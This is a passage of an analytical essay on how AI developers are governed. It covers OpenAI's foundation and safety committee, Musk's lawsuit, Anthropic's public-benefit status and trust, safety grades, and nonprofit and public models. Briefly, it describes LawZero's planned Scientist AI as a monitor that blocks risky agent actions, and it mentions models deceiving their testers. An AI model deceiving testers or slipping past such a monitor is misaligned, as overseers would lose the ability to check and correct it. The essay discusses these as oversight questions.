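| Selling the company or changing its mission | The company, with the foundation's written approval | California must have 21 days' notice |
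| Prices, products, lobbying | The company's board and managers | The general duties of a PBC |

The foundation has 26% of the votes and needs a little over a third to block the removal of a director, so it would need allies with another 7% or 8%. If everybody voted, shareholders who wanted to remove a director against its wishes would need Microsoft and about five-sixths of the remaining shares. That coalition would be difficult to assemble, and even if it succeeded, the foundation would choose the replacement. But the foundation's stake will shrink if the company issues more shares or the foundation sells some to pay for grants.

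The overlap between the boards is a bigger weakness. If the foundation's directors used their power to dismiss the company's directors, they would mostly be dismissing themselves. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance. The settlement gave OpenAI a year to have a second director serve only on the foundation's board, but two such directors are still a small minority of eight.

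The strongest terms concern safety. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would not require either step. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, whereas directors of an ordinary PBC balance its mission against shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and see the information its directors get.

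The duty's scope depends on what counts as a safety question. Releasing a model clearly counts, but lobbying against a safety law might not, and Not For Private Gain describes the lack of explicit coverage for lobbying as a shortcoming. Doubling spending on capabilities while keeping safety research the same size might not count either.

The nonprofit also lost its right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had reserved for it before 2025 and excluded from Microsoft's licence. That right would have let the nonprofit decide not to sell AGI at all. The nonprofit now has only its safety powers and its right to choose directors. OpenAI still promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before it does. But the promise is in a published statement of principles and not in the company's charter, so Not For Private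 Gain questions whether it legally binds the company.

### What the states can enforce

According to Delaware's statement, its attorney general acts for OpenAI's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", though the state has about a million people.

The attorneys general can take the foundation's directors to court for breaching their duty to the mission, for example if they put profit first and approved a release they knew was dangerous. They can also enforce the terms of the settlement. California can bring disputes to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The company's senior staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter, and members of the foundation's board must be available twice a year. If OpenAI plans to change the mission or give up the foundation's control, the state can hire experts to review the plan at the foundation's expense.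 The 21 days' notice gives the state time to ask a court to intervene, but does not give it a veto.

The states now have little authority over the company's ordinary business decisions. Before 2025 the nonprofit controlled the company's management, so in principle an attorney general could question almost anything the company did. Officials may use their narrower authority more, though, because of the regular meetings.

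California also has an economic interest in OpenAI. The first term of its agreement keeps both headquarters in the state, and the preamble mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit. An attorney general who has bargained for a company's presence may hesitate to sue to stop its most profitable product. Private critics can't easily sue in the attorney general's place. The attorney general refused Musk's request for permission to sue on California's behalf, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

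### The foundation's money

The foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made the foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets. These interests consisted of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The nonprofit had started 2025 with about $14 million. The New York Times took the $167 billion figure from a tax filing it obtained, and its report is quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

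According to the same filing, the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. That is 0.02% of its assets, but the comparison is unfair because it did not receive the shares until late October. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that the foundation pledged at least $1 billion for 2026, for areas including life sciences, jobs and community programmes. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an account of the filing by the Chinese outlet IT之家.

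The OpenAI Foundation's 2026 giving of $1 billion is large for a charity but less than 1% of its $167 billion in assets. American private foundations must generally give away about 5% of their assets each year. That would be over $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is not legally a private foundation. It has promised $25 billion in total without a timetable, which would take 25 years at the 2026 rate. It has some reason to give slowly, since shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell.

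Whether the charity got a fair price for the caps depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would all have been reached once the company had paid out $4 trillion, and that the nonprofit would have received 2% of everything up to then and all of the rest. (OpenAI has not disclosed the real terms, so the $4 trillion is only for illustration.)

| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit's share, old terms | Foundation's share at 26% |
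|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $4 trillion | $80 billion | $1.04 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $6.08 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The old terms become better for the charity at about $5.3 trillion. If the caps had a different total, the threshold would be about 1.3 times that total. So the charity gained in every case except extreme success, the case the caps were meant for. The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This would make up some of the difference, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much.

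The new stake also gives the foundation a financial reason to avoid delay. If halting a release lowered OpenAI's share price by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.4 billion, more than the minimum it pledged for all of 2026. The directors wouldn't lose that money personally, so Hansmann's argument still has some force, but they would know that the loss left less money for grants.

### Musk v. OpenAI

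Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, in 2024. He accused them of turning a charity he had paid for into a business that made them rich. His November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims, but only two remained after he dropped the fraud claims just before the trial, Fortune (2026) reported. One was unjust enrichment. The other was breach of charitable trust, the allegation that OpenAI had used his gifts for something other than their charitable purpose. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

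Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the 2025 restructuring. He also sought $150 billion in damages, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations came with no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). They also pointed out that Musk owned a rival AI company. That gave him a motive to sue but does not affect whether he was right.

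On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. He had filed the claims in August 2024. The law allowed three years for the charitable trust claim, so the harm had to date from after August 2021, and two years for unjust enrichment, so that harm had to date from after August 2022. Musk said he had understood the extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury did not accept this. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

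The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors or whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. The attorneys general had not settled these questions either, because California's agreement, by its terms, does not affect anyone's rights in other cases.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. His company xAI brought an appeal there in the summer, but in a separate case about trade secrets. Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal against the verdict would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026), and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI are still open. On 1 July the judge appointed a mediator for them and every other claim without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for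 antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026).

The case shows one reason a charity's purpose can be hard to enforce. OpenAI changed in steps over ten years, and each step looked modest compared with the one after it. A donor has little harm to show at the first step, but may be too late to sue by the time the harm is obvious.

### Lost purpose or continued control

OpenAI argues that its mission has not changed and that it has found better ways to pursue it. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, points out that the nonprofit still controls the company and that its stake grows as the company succeeds. A charity that had refused commercial money in 2019 would probably have fallen far behind Google by now and have very little influence over frontier AI, even if it had kept its principles.

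Critics reply that the charity now serves the company that OpenAI created to serve it. Not For Private Gain considers the restructuring contrary to the mission, though much better than the December 2024 plan. Large grants don't answer this objection, because OpenAI's stated purpose was to make sure AGI benefits everyone, and a foundation could fund medical research just as well with shares in an oil company. Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP that whether the product itself serves humanity matters as much as what happens to the money.

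Both sides are partly right, because the foundation is far richer than the old nonprofit was but has less control over the business. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the foundation would use its safety powers when doing so was expensive, and its behaviour so far fits either view.

The clearest evidence that OpenAI's safety committee can overrule managers would be a case in which it stopped a model that they wanted to release and customers wanted to buy. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would count if the committee forced it on reluctant managers, but it would be much weaker evidence if the committee agreed to a decision they had already made. OpenAI could publish the committee's decisions and reasons without revealing anything useful to an attacker. It could also disclose how many full-time staff the committee has, since a few part-time directors cannot check the work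 of thousands of engineers.

The foundation's grants are another test. If it paid independent researchers to look for dangerous faults in OpenAI's models and let them publish the results, it would be doing something that a company's marketing department would not. This would be awkward for some of the people in charge, because Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the foundation's work on AI risks, co-founded OpenAI, and a former OpenAI vice president runs its work with civil society.

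Even a good record would have to be compared with the records of other companies. If Google, which is not controlled by a nonprofit, delayed similar models for similar reasons, the foundation would deserve little of the credit.

Commercial pressure on OpenAI is growing. In November its revenue had barely grown in two months and was about 20% below its internal target. On 3 December Brockman told staff that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months, and that investors would examine the business more closely once it was listed, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for the listing in June. Before it can sell shares to the public, it must publish a prospectus describing the warrant and each class of shares, which should let outsiders estimate what the charity received for giving up the caps.

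## Public-benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI was founded as a charity, and ten years later its business became a public-benefit corporation (PBC). Anthropic has been a PBC since its founding in 2021, but its founders thought the form was too weak by itself. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it reasoned that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, while the general public has no contract with the company and no way to charge it for harm. A PBC's directors are allowed to consider the public's interests, but the public can't elect, dismiss or sue them. Anthropic therefore gave the trust, which has no financial stake in the company, the right to choose some of the company's directors, and eventually most of them.

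### What Delaware law requires

Delaware law does not specify how much weight a PBC's directors must give each interest they must balance. Directors meet this duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and avoid a choice that no person of sound judgement would approve. Owning shares in the company is not by itself a conflict. Directors who get the balance wrong usually owe no damages, unless the company's charter says otherwise.

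These rules protect directors who release a dangerous model almost as well as those who delay it. The law permits directors to give up profit but would rarely require them to. A board has probably met its legal duties if it reads the test results, hears from its safety staff and decides that the benefits outweigh the risk.

Few people have both the right and a reason to sue. Shareholders may pool their holdings to reach the $2 million threshold, or about 20,600 Anthropic shares at the closing price on the first day of trading. A campaigning charity could afford that. But most shareholders who won such a case would have paid legal fees and lowered their own returns.

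At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement of its public-benefit objectives, the standards its board chose to measure progress, and how well it has done. The law does not require an outside audit of the statement or its publication, though a charter can.

A PBC can also become an ordinary company. Until 2020 this required approval from two-thirds of the voting shares, but now the board can propose a charter amendment and a simple majority can approve it. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general votes, so they could normally supply that majority alone. Unless the charter sets a higher threshold, the main obstacle would be the board, which has to propose the change first.

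A company can drop this status quietly, as Elon Musk's xAI did. It started in 2023 as a benefit corporation under a similar Nevada law and had given up the status by May 2024, CNBC reported in August 2025. Hardly anyone noticed for more than a year, even though Musk spent most of that time accusing OpenAI in court of abandoning its public purpose.

### The trust and the directors it elects

Anthropic's trust elects directors through a special share called Class T. It is legally a purpose trust, which means it has no named beneficiaries and serves a purpose, in this case the same one as the company's. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by lawyers who helped design the trust, it could at first elect one of five directors, a number that would rise to three with time and fundraising. The board has since grown to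 seven seats, and the trust now fills four of them.

The trust has places for five trustees. They own no Anthropic shares, receive none of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and since then the trustees have elected their successors to one-year terms in consultation with the company. Anthropic described this process when former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke became a trustee in 2026.

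Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, is the only original trustee who remains. The other current trustees are Bernanke, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust to become an Anthropic executive.

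The trust has not always used its full power over the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who held each seat on 7 October. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The trust had chosen only three of the six directors, and the charter let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the empty seat.

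The company must also notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. The trust can't veto these steps, but the notice gives trustees time to lobby the directors or replace them.

Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on its nominating committee. A separate committee on safety and risk consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust elected.

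### Who can overrule the trust

Shareholders can change or abolish the trust without the trustees' consent if a supermajority agrees, reportedly 85% of the voting power. Anthropic called this a failsafe, because no one could expect to get such an unusual arrangement right the first time. It set the required majority to rise as the trust gained directors.

If the 85% refers to general votes, the founders can block any attempt to remove the trust. To remove it themselves, they would need about 70% of the votes that other people hold. Overruling the trust may be easier. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees can do this together. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry no right to profits and can be voted only on special matters. They get these almost entirely in proportion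 to the stock they have pledged to charity.

If thezvi is right, the trust is well protected from outside investors but much less so from the people it is supposed to check. To override the trustees, the founders would need most employees on their side, which is plausible if the trustees are blocking a release that would make everyone at the company richer. But staff who have pledged stock to charity may be more cautious than the average shareholder.

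The trust should gain influence as the founders leave. Lichtenberg reported that the founders' special share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the other directors, but the board would divide into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all of those directors at once.

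### A release that the tests argue against

Suppose a developer has finished a model that customers want. Its safety team thinks there is a 2% chance that the model will help someone cause a catastrophe, and that six more months of work would cut the chance to 1%. The delay would cost shareholders $30 billion. A catastrophe would cost the company $1 trillion and everyone else $5 trillion.

Delay saves shareholders an expected $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion), so on balance it costs them $20 billion. But it saves everyone else an expected $50 billion, which makes it worthwhile for society by $30 billion. (This leaves out customers' losses from waiting, and it assumes that no rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.)

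| | Ordinary company | PBC | PBC with Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the directors delay? | Yes, if they can argue that it serves shareholders in the long run | Yes, for outsiders' sake | Yes, for outsiders' sake |
| Must they delay? | No | Almost never | Almost never |
| Who can replace directors who release the model? | Shareholders | Shareholders | The trust, for four of seven |
| Who can replace directors who delay it? | Shareholders | Shareholders | The founders, for three of seven |
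| Who can sue over the decision? | Shareholders | Shareholders with 2% or $2 million | Shareholders with 2% or $2 million |

In an ordinary company, directors who admitted that a delay would cost shareholders $20 billion on balance would be in a weak legal position. In practice they would probably justify the delay by saying that a disaster would ruin the company's reputation, and a court would seldom second-guess them. The public-benefit corporation form lets directors give the real reason and ask openly how much harm outsiders might suffer, but it doesn't change who can vote them out.

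If the chief executive wanted to release a model, the four directors elected by Anthropic's trust could outvote the other three. If those four declined to do so, the trustees could replace them with people who would order a delay. Public shareholders could only sell their shares or sue, and the founders could not use their ordinary votes to remove the trust's directors. Amazon and Google, whose stakes were each worth over $100 billion at the offer price, hold mostly non-voting shares.

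But all this takes time, and the trustees have to know what is happening. An ordinary release is not among the publicly known events that require notice, so the trustees might depend on managers or directors to tell them. With the fourth seat empty, as in October, the vote could split three to three and the chief executive would win. The trustees have no money at stake, but the directors who vote on a release may lose money from a delay, since company directors often receive part of their pay in shares.

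After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, worried investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. But Anthropic's trustees could choose directors who would dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic also depends on staff who can leave and on cloud companies that own part of it, so a trust that forced out Dario Amodei over safety might well lose, as OpenAI's board did.

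### Legal form and safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades developers on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. It published two editions in 2025.

| Developer | Legal form | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | C+ | C+ |
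| OpenAI | Under a nonprofit; PBC from October 2025 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | C− | C |
| xAI | Ordinary company, formerly a benefit corporation | D | D |
| Meta | Ordinary company | D | D |
| Z.ai | Ordinary company | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary company | F | D |
| Alibaba | Ordinary company | Not graded | D− |

In December the two PBCs had the two best scores of eight. If legal form were unrelated to safety and every ranking were equally likely, the chance of this would be one in 28. This evidence is weaker than it appears because it depends on OpenAI's small lead over Google. If the two had swapped places, the chance of a result at least as favourable to PBCs would be one in 14. Google and Meta have the same legal form, yet the gap between their scores is much wider than the gap between Google's score and either PBC's.

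A bigger problem is that companies choose their own legal form. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and chose an unusual structure because they were already worried about safety, and they might have run an ordinary company much the same way. Anthropic also sells largely to businesses, which may demand more reassurance than the users of a social network. Two PBCs are too few to separate the effect of the legal form from the effects of founders, customers or wealth, and adding more ordinary companies to the comparison wouldn't help.

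Comparing the same company before and after it changes legal form is a better test, but OpenAI is the only graded company that changed between the editions. Its grade rose one step, from C to C+, and Google's also rose one step over the same period without changing form. This is weak evidence against an effect, because little time had passed since OpenAI's restructuring and OpenAI was already controlled by a nonprofit. xAI gave up its public-benefit status before the index began, so its grades can't be used for this comparison.

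The grades partly measure disclosure. Companies get credit for publishing detailed safety policies, but the panel can't easily check how staff behave under a deadline. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than today's, so Anthropic's structure had not produced a good grade on the risk that most concerned its founders.

Anthropic's record shows that a company can change its promises while keeping its corporate structure. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, implied that it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A critic cited in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says employees compared this to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It had good arguments, since a pause by one company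 might just give the lead to a less careful one. But neither its duties as a PBC nor the trust prevented the change, and Anthropic can make the same argument whenever a pause is expensive.

### The case against the trust

Critics' most basic complaint is that, as of early October 2026, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trustees can appoint. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* also raised the worry that the company and long-standing groups of large shareholders can enforce the trust agreement in court, but the public cannot. This may be a normal arrangement that matters only if trustees break the rules. Still, an attorney general can take OpenAI's foundation to court for neglecting its mission, and nobody with a similar public duty seems able to do this to Anthropic's trustees.

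The share prospectus addresses part of the complaint. It describes the voting rights in detail, and it is more reliable than a blog post because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks lawsuits and penalties. But a description leaves out clauses that could matter in a dispute. Anthropic could easily publish both agreements, and it is hard to think of a good reason not to.

Another complaint is that the trustees may not be independent enough of the company they oversee. They consult it before choosing their successors, and moves like Cuéllar's to an executive job add to outsiders' doubts. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a financial interest in pleasing managers, even without owning shares. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for several years after they leave would largely solve this problem.

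The prospectus says trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The original five included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research centre, but none of the current four is known mainly for work on AI safety. thezvi describes the trust as a good-governance body more than a safety body. Bernanke's experience of financial crises may be very useful in an emergency, but he would probably need help to judge whether a model was deceiving its testers.

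It is hard to name a better way to choose the trustees than letting them appoint their own successors. If investors chose them, the trust would lose its purpose. A government could choose them, but it might use the power for its own ends, and Anthropic has already had a serious dispute with the Pentagon. One compromise would let the trustees keep this power but reserve a seat or two for nominees of outside scientific bodies.

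### Pressure from the stock market

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). The shares now trade on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. Investors paid $83 a share in the offering, above the $70 to $78 the company first proposed, and the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November. The offering totalled about $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy more shares, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026).

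Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* had suggested that some investors might pay less because of the company's public duties. NDTV Profit noted that Anthropic had warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. The strong demand for shares suggests that few were put off. Investors may have accepted the risk, or thought that Anthropic would never do anything very expensive for safety.

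Safety campaigners criticised Anthropic in the week of its stock market listing. An open letter accused the company of a "reckless attempt to amass power", and the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon joined a protest outside its headquarters, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes the reply from Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would not bend to business or political pressure.

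The prospectus is more cautious. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic won't slow the growth of AI's capabilities unless the rest of the industry does too, and it expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. This is strictly compatible with Amodei's promise, because a company can hold back each unsafe model while racing to build the next one. But if the trustees wanted Anthropic to slow down alone, they would have to oppose its published business plan.

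Shareholders cannot vote the trust's directors out, so market pressure would have to work in other ways, such as through the staff. Most existing holders cannot sell for up to 180 days, and employees could sell at most a tenth of their shares on the first day, so a decision that lowered the price this winter would hurt people still waiting to sell. The founders have similar incentives on a larger scale. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) put their combined stake at nearly $150 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of it, but each would still keep over $4 billion.

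The other is through Anthropic's bills. It has promised to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses them, so delaying a model would cut its income without cutting these costs. It can afford one delay. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, The Tech Portal reported, and the listing and private share sale have since added well over $100 billion. Together these are more than three times the purchases and leases due within a year, but only about a quarter of its total commitments. Anthropic will therefore need either very fast growth or more money from investors, who will be less willing to provide it if the trust has often stopped releases.

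## Models built by nonprofits and public bodies

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation both oversee companies that need investors' money to train their next models. A few organisations train models without investors, relying on gifts, grants and time on public supercomputers. They publish far more about their models than companies do, but none has a model close to the frontier.

### Ai2 and EleutherAI

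Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle in 2014. It has about 200 staff, and its best-known language models are called Olmo. Companies that release open-weight models usually publish little beyond the finished weights, but Ai2 also publishes the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different points in training. Researchers can use these to check whether a model had already seen the answer to a test question, or to restart training partway through with different data.

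*Olmo 3* introduced Ai2's flagship family of models in November 2025. A year later Ai2 released Olmicro, five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. They share one design and training recipe, so researchers can study how abilities change with size. According to Ai2, outsiders have used its open models to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge.

Ai2's main funder is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions. The US National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia are also backing a five-year, $152 million project to build open models for scientific research. These sums are large for a research institute, but the foundation's whole endowment would cover only about four weeks of Anthropic's recent computing bills.

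Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, left in March 2026 because he wanted to work on the largest models. Bill Hilf, the chair of Ai2's board, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Farhadi soon joined Microsoft, along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two senior researchers, one of whom had co-led the Olmo project. People with knowledge of the situation also told GeekWire that the foundation was replacing Ai2's general yearly funding with grants for specific proposals, and would probably favour practical uses of AI over new open models. The foundation said its strategy was still under development.

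Ai2's more recent funding fits the same pattern. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November Google gave it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change. This may well be a better use of charitable money than trying to catch up with OpenAI. But it supports the warning in *Build AI by the People, for the People* (Schneier, c. 2023) that nonprofits can't replace a public developer, because their donors and leaders may change course without asking the public.

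EleutherAI is smaller and less formal. It began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server, became a nonprofit institute in 2023, and has relied heavily on donated computing. Its Pythia models, released in 2023 with checkpoints, quickly became standard research tools. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reports about 900,000 monthly downloads of Pythia in May 2025, against 29,000 for one of Ai2's models and 6 million for a small model from Meta. Downloads are a crude measure, since one automated system can account for thousands, but they suggest most people who want an open-weight model choose one from a company.

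### Apertus and other public models

Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released the model Apertus in September 2025. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders (a data scientist, not the senator) and Schneier (2026) present it as the leading example of public AI. Researchers already on public salaries built it with a supercomputer the country already owned, so much of its cost never appeared as a separate budget. They selected the training data to comply with European copyright rules and published the means to reconstruct it, along with the model's weights and code. Sanders and Schneier admit that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on benchmarks.

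Other European efforts have been similar. BigScience, an international group of researchers, trained the BLOOM model on a French public supercomputer in 2022. Sweden trained GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish and other Nordic languages. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of about 20 universities, companies and computing centres, started work in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million.

The amount of computation used to train each model roughly indicates how far it is from the frontier. The table estimates this amount with the 6 × N × D rule and compares it with a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Companies seldom disclose the size of their runs, and the largest are probably bigger than this.

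| Model | Year | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | The larger run is bigger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 310 times |
| Pythia (largest) | 2023 | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²² | 5,600 times |
| Olmo 3 (largest) | 2025 | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 times |
| Apertus (largest) | 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 19 times |

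A model's ability grows much more slowly than the computing used to train it, so a model trained with a hundredth of the computing is not a hundred times worse. Good data and training methods can also make up some of the difference. But frontier models have advanced since 2025, and most of these organizations have no plan to train a model twenty times larger.

### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Unlike the agents that companies sell, this system would have no goals of its own and would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. One use would be to check those companies' agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and a control program would block the action if the chance were too high.

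LawZero started with about US$30 million from donors, according to The Logic, and had roughly 30 employees in 2026. In September Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reported shares of C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. LawZero (2026) said it would use the money to hire researchers, open a Berlin office and set up its own computing capacity in Canada with two local companies. Scientist AI was still under development at the time, so nobody yet knows how far it is from the frontier.

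LawZero says it became a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures", as quoted in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Canada and Germany now provide most of its money, and their ministers justified the grant partly by national control of technology and jobs. Neither government has obviously asked for anything improper, but a laboratory that plans its computing around a government grant has a reason to keep that government happy. Bengio seems aware of the danger. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and that this is why LawZero has recruited a strong board.

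### The case for a public option

The Roosevelt Institute describes a public option as a government programme that provides an important service at a reasonable cost and coexists with private sellers. Public libraries and post offices are examples. A 2019 New York Times article called for a public AI research consortium. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) describes several forms that public AI could take, including a chatbot service, a national agency modelled on a health service, and a network of library-like bodies that help people use many different models.

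Supporters of public models argue that anyone could inspect them. This is an advantage over a commercial service, where a researcher sees only the answers and the company may change the model without notice. But openness depends on what the builder publishes, and the nonprofit Ai2 already publishes as much as any government is likely to. A state could instead add funding that doesn't depend on one family's foundation.

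A second argument is about competition. Schneier argues in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, a short essay from March 2024, that a public model sets a baseline of price, quality and ethics that companies have to match or exceed. The effect on price would probably be small, because OpenAI is already cutting prices and anyone can download a capable model for free. The effect on ethics could be larger. Apertus is evidence against any company's claim that it cannot train a useful model without ignoring copyright. But the company can reply that Apertus is much weaker than its own product, and the baseline puts less pressure on companies as that gap widens.

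Public money could also pay for work that companies neglect because it doesn't sell. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (September 2024), Sitaraman and Pascal contrast the billions that technology firms have spent on choosing which advertisements people see with the little spent on improving veterans' benefits. They are right about the incentive, which Arrow would have expected. But an AI model is only one component of most such projects. A benefits agency could adapt a company's open-weight model and spend its whole budget on the part that nobody else will pay for.

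The argument from independence looks stronger now than it did in 2024. Sitaraman and Pascal worried that a supplier might overcharge a government that had no alternative, or withhold a service over a political disagreement. Lockwood replied the same year in *A critique of the call for public AI*, asking when a major technology company had ever done this. Anthropic and the Pentagon have since clashed over how the military may use Anthropic's models. Other countries have a further worry, because the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 and their citizens had no vote on the decision.

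Having its own model gives a country only partial protection. The Swiss supercomputer, for example, runs on Nvidia chips. Sanders and Schneier also warn against confusing public AI with "sovereign AI", a label that large technology companies use to sell to governments. A country can spend a great deal on sovereign AI and get a data centre on its soil without any say over the model.

### Who pays, who decides and who runs it

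Supporters of a public option disagree about how much the state should own. Sitaraman and Pascal want public data centres, public models and many more technical staff in government. They complain that existing American programmes rely too much on companies, such as the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time partly donated by companies. Schneier thinks the government could leave chips, data centres and most applications to private firms and concentrate on the model, where the important design choices are made. His version is far cheaper, but a government that ran its model on Amazon's computers would still depend on Amazon.

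Somebody also has to choose the training data. Vincent and colleagues ask whether the builders must remove personal information, whether they may use copyrighted books on the grounds that the model serves the public, and what offensive material they should leave out. They suggest that public hearings, votes or records of how citizens use the service could guide the answers, but they don't say who decides when these conflict. A legislature could set broad rules in law and leave the details to an independent board, as many countries do with public broadcasters.

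Deciding what a public model should refuse is harder, because a public service should be open to everyone but shouldn't help anyone make a poison. If the public body keeps the weights private, it can decide what the model refuses and watch for abuse. If it publishes the weights, its rules apply only to people who use its own service, because anyone else can retrain a copy to answer everything. So a public body has to choose between full openness and control over misuse. The choice is easy for a weak model, which can't do much harm.

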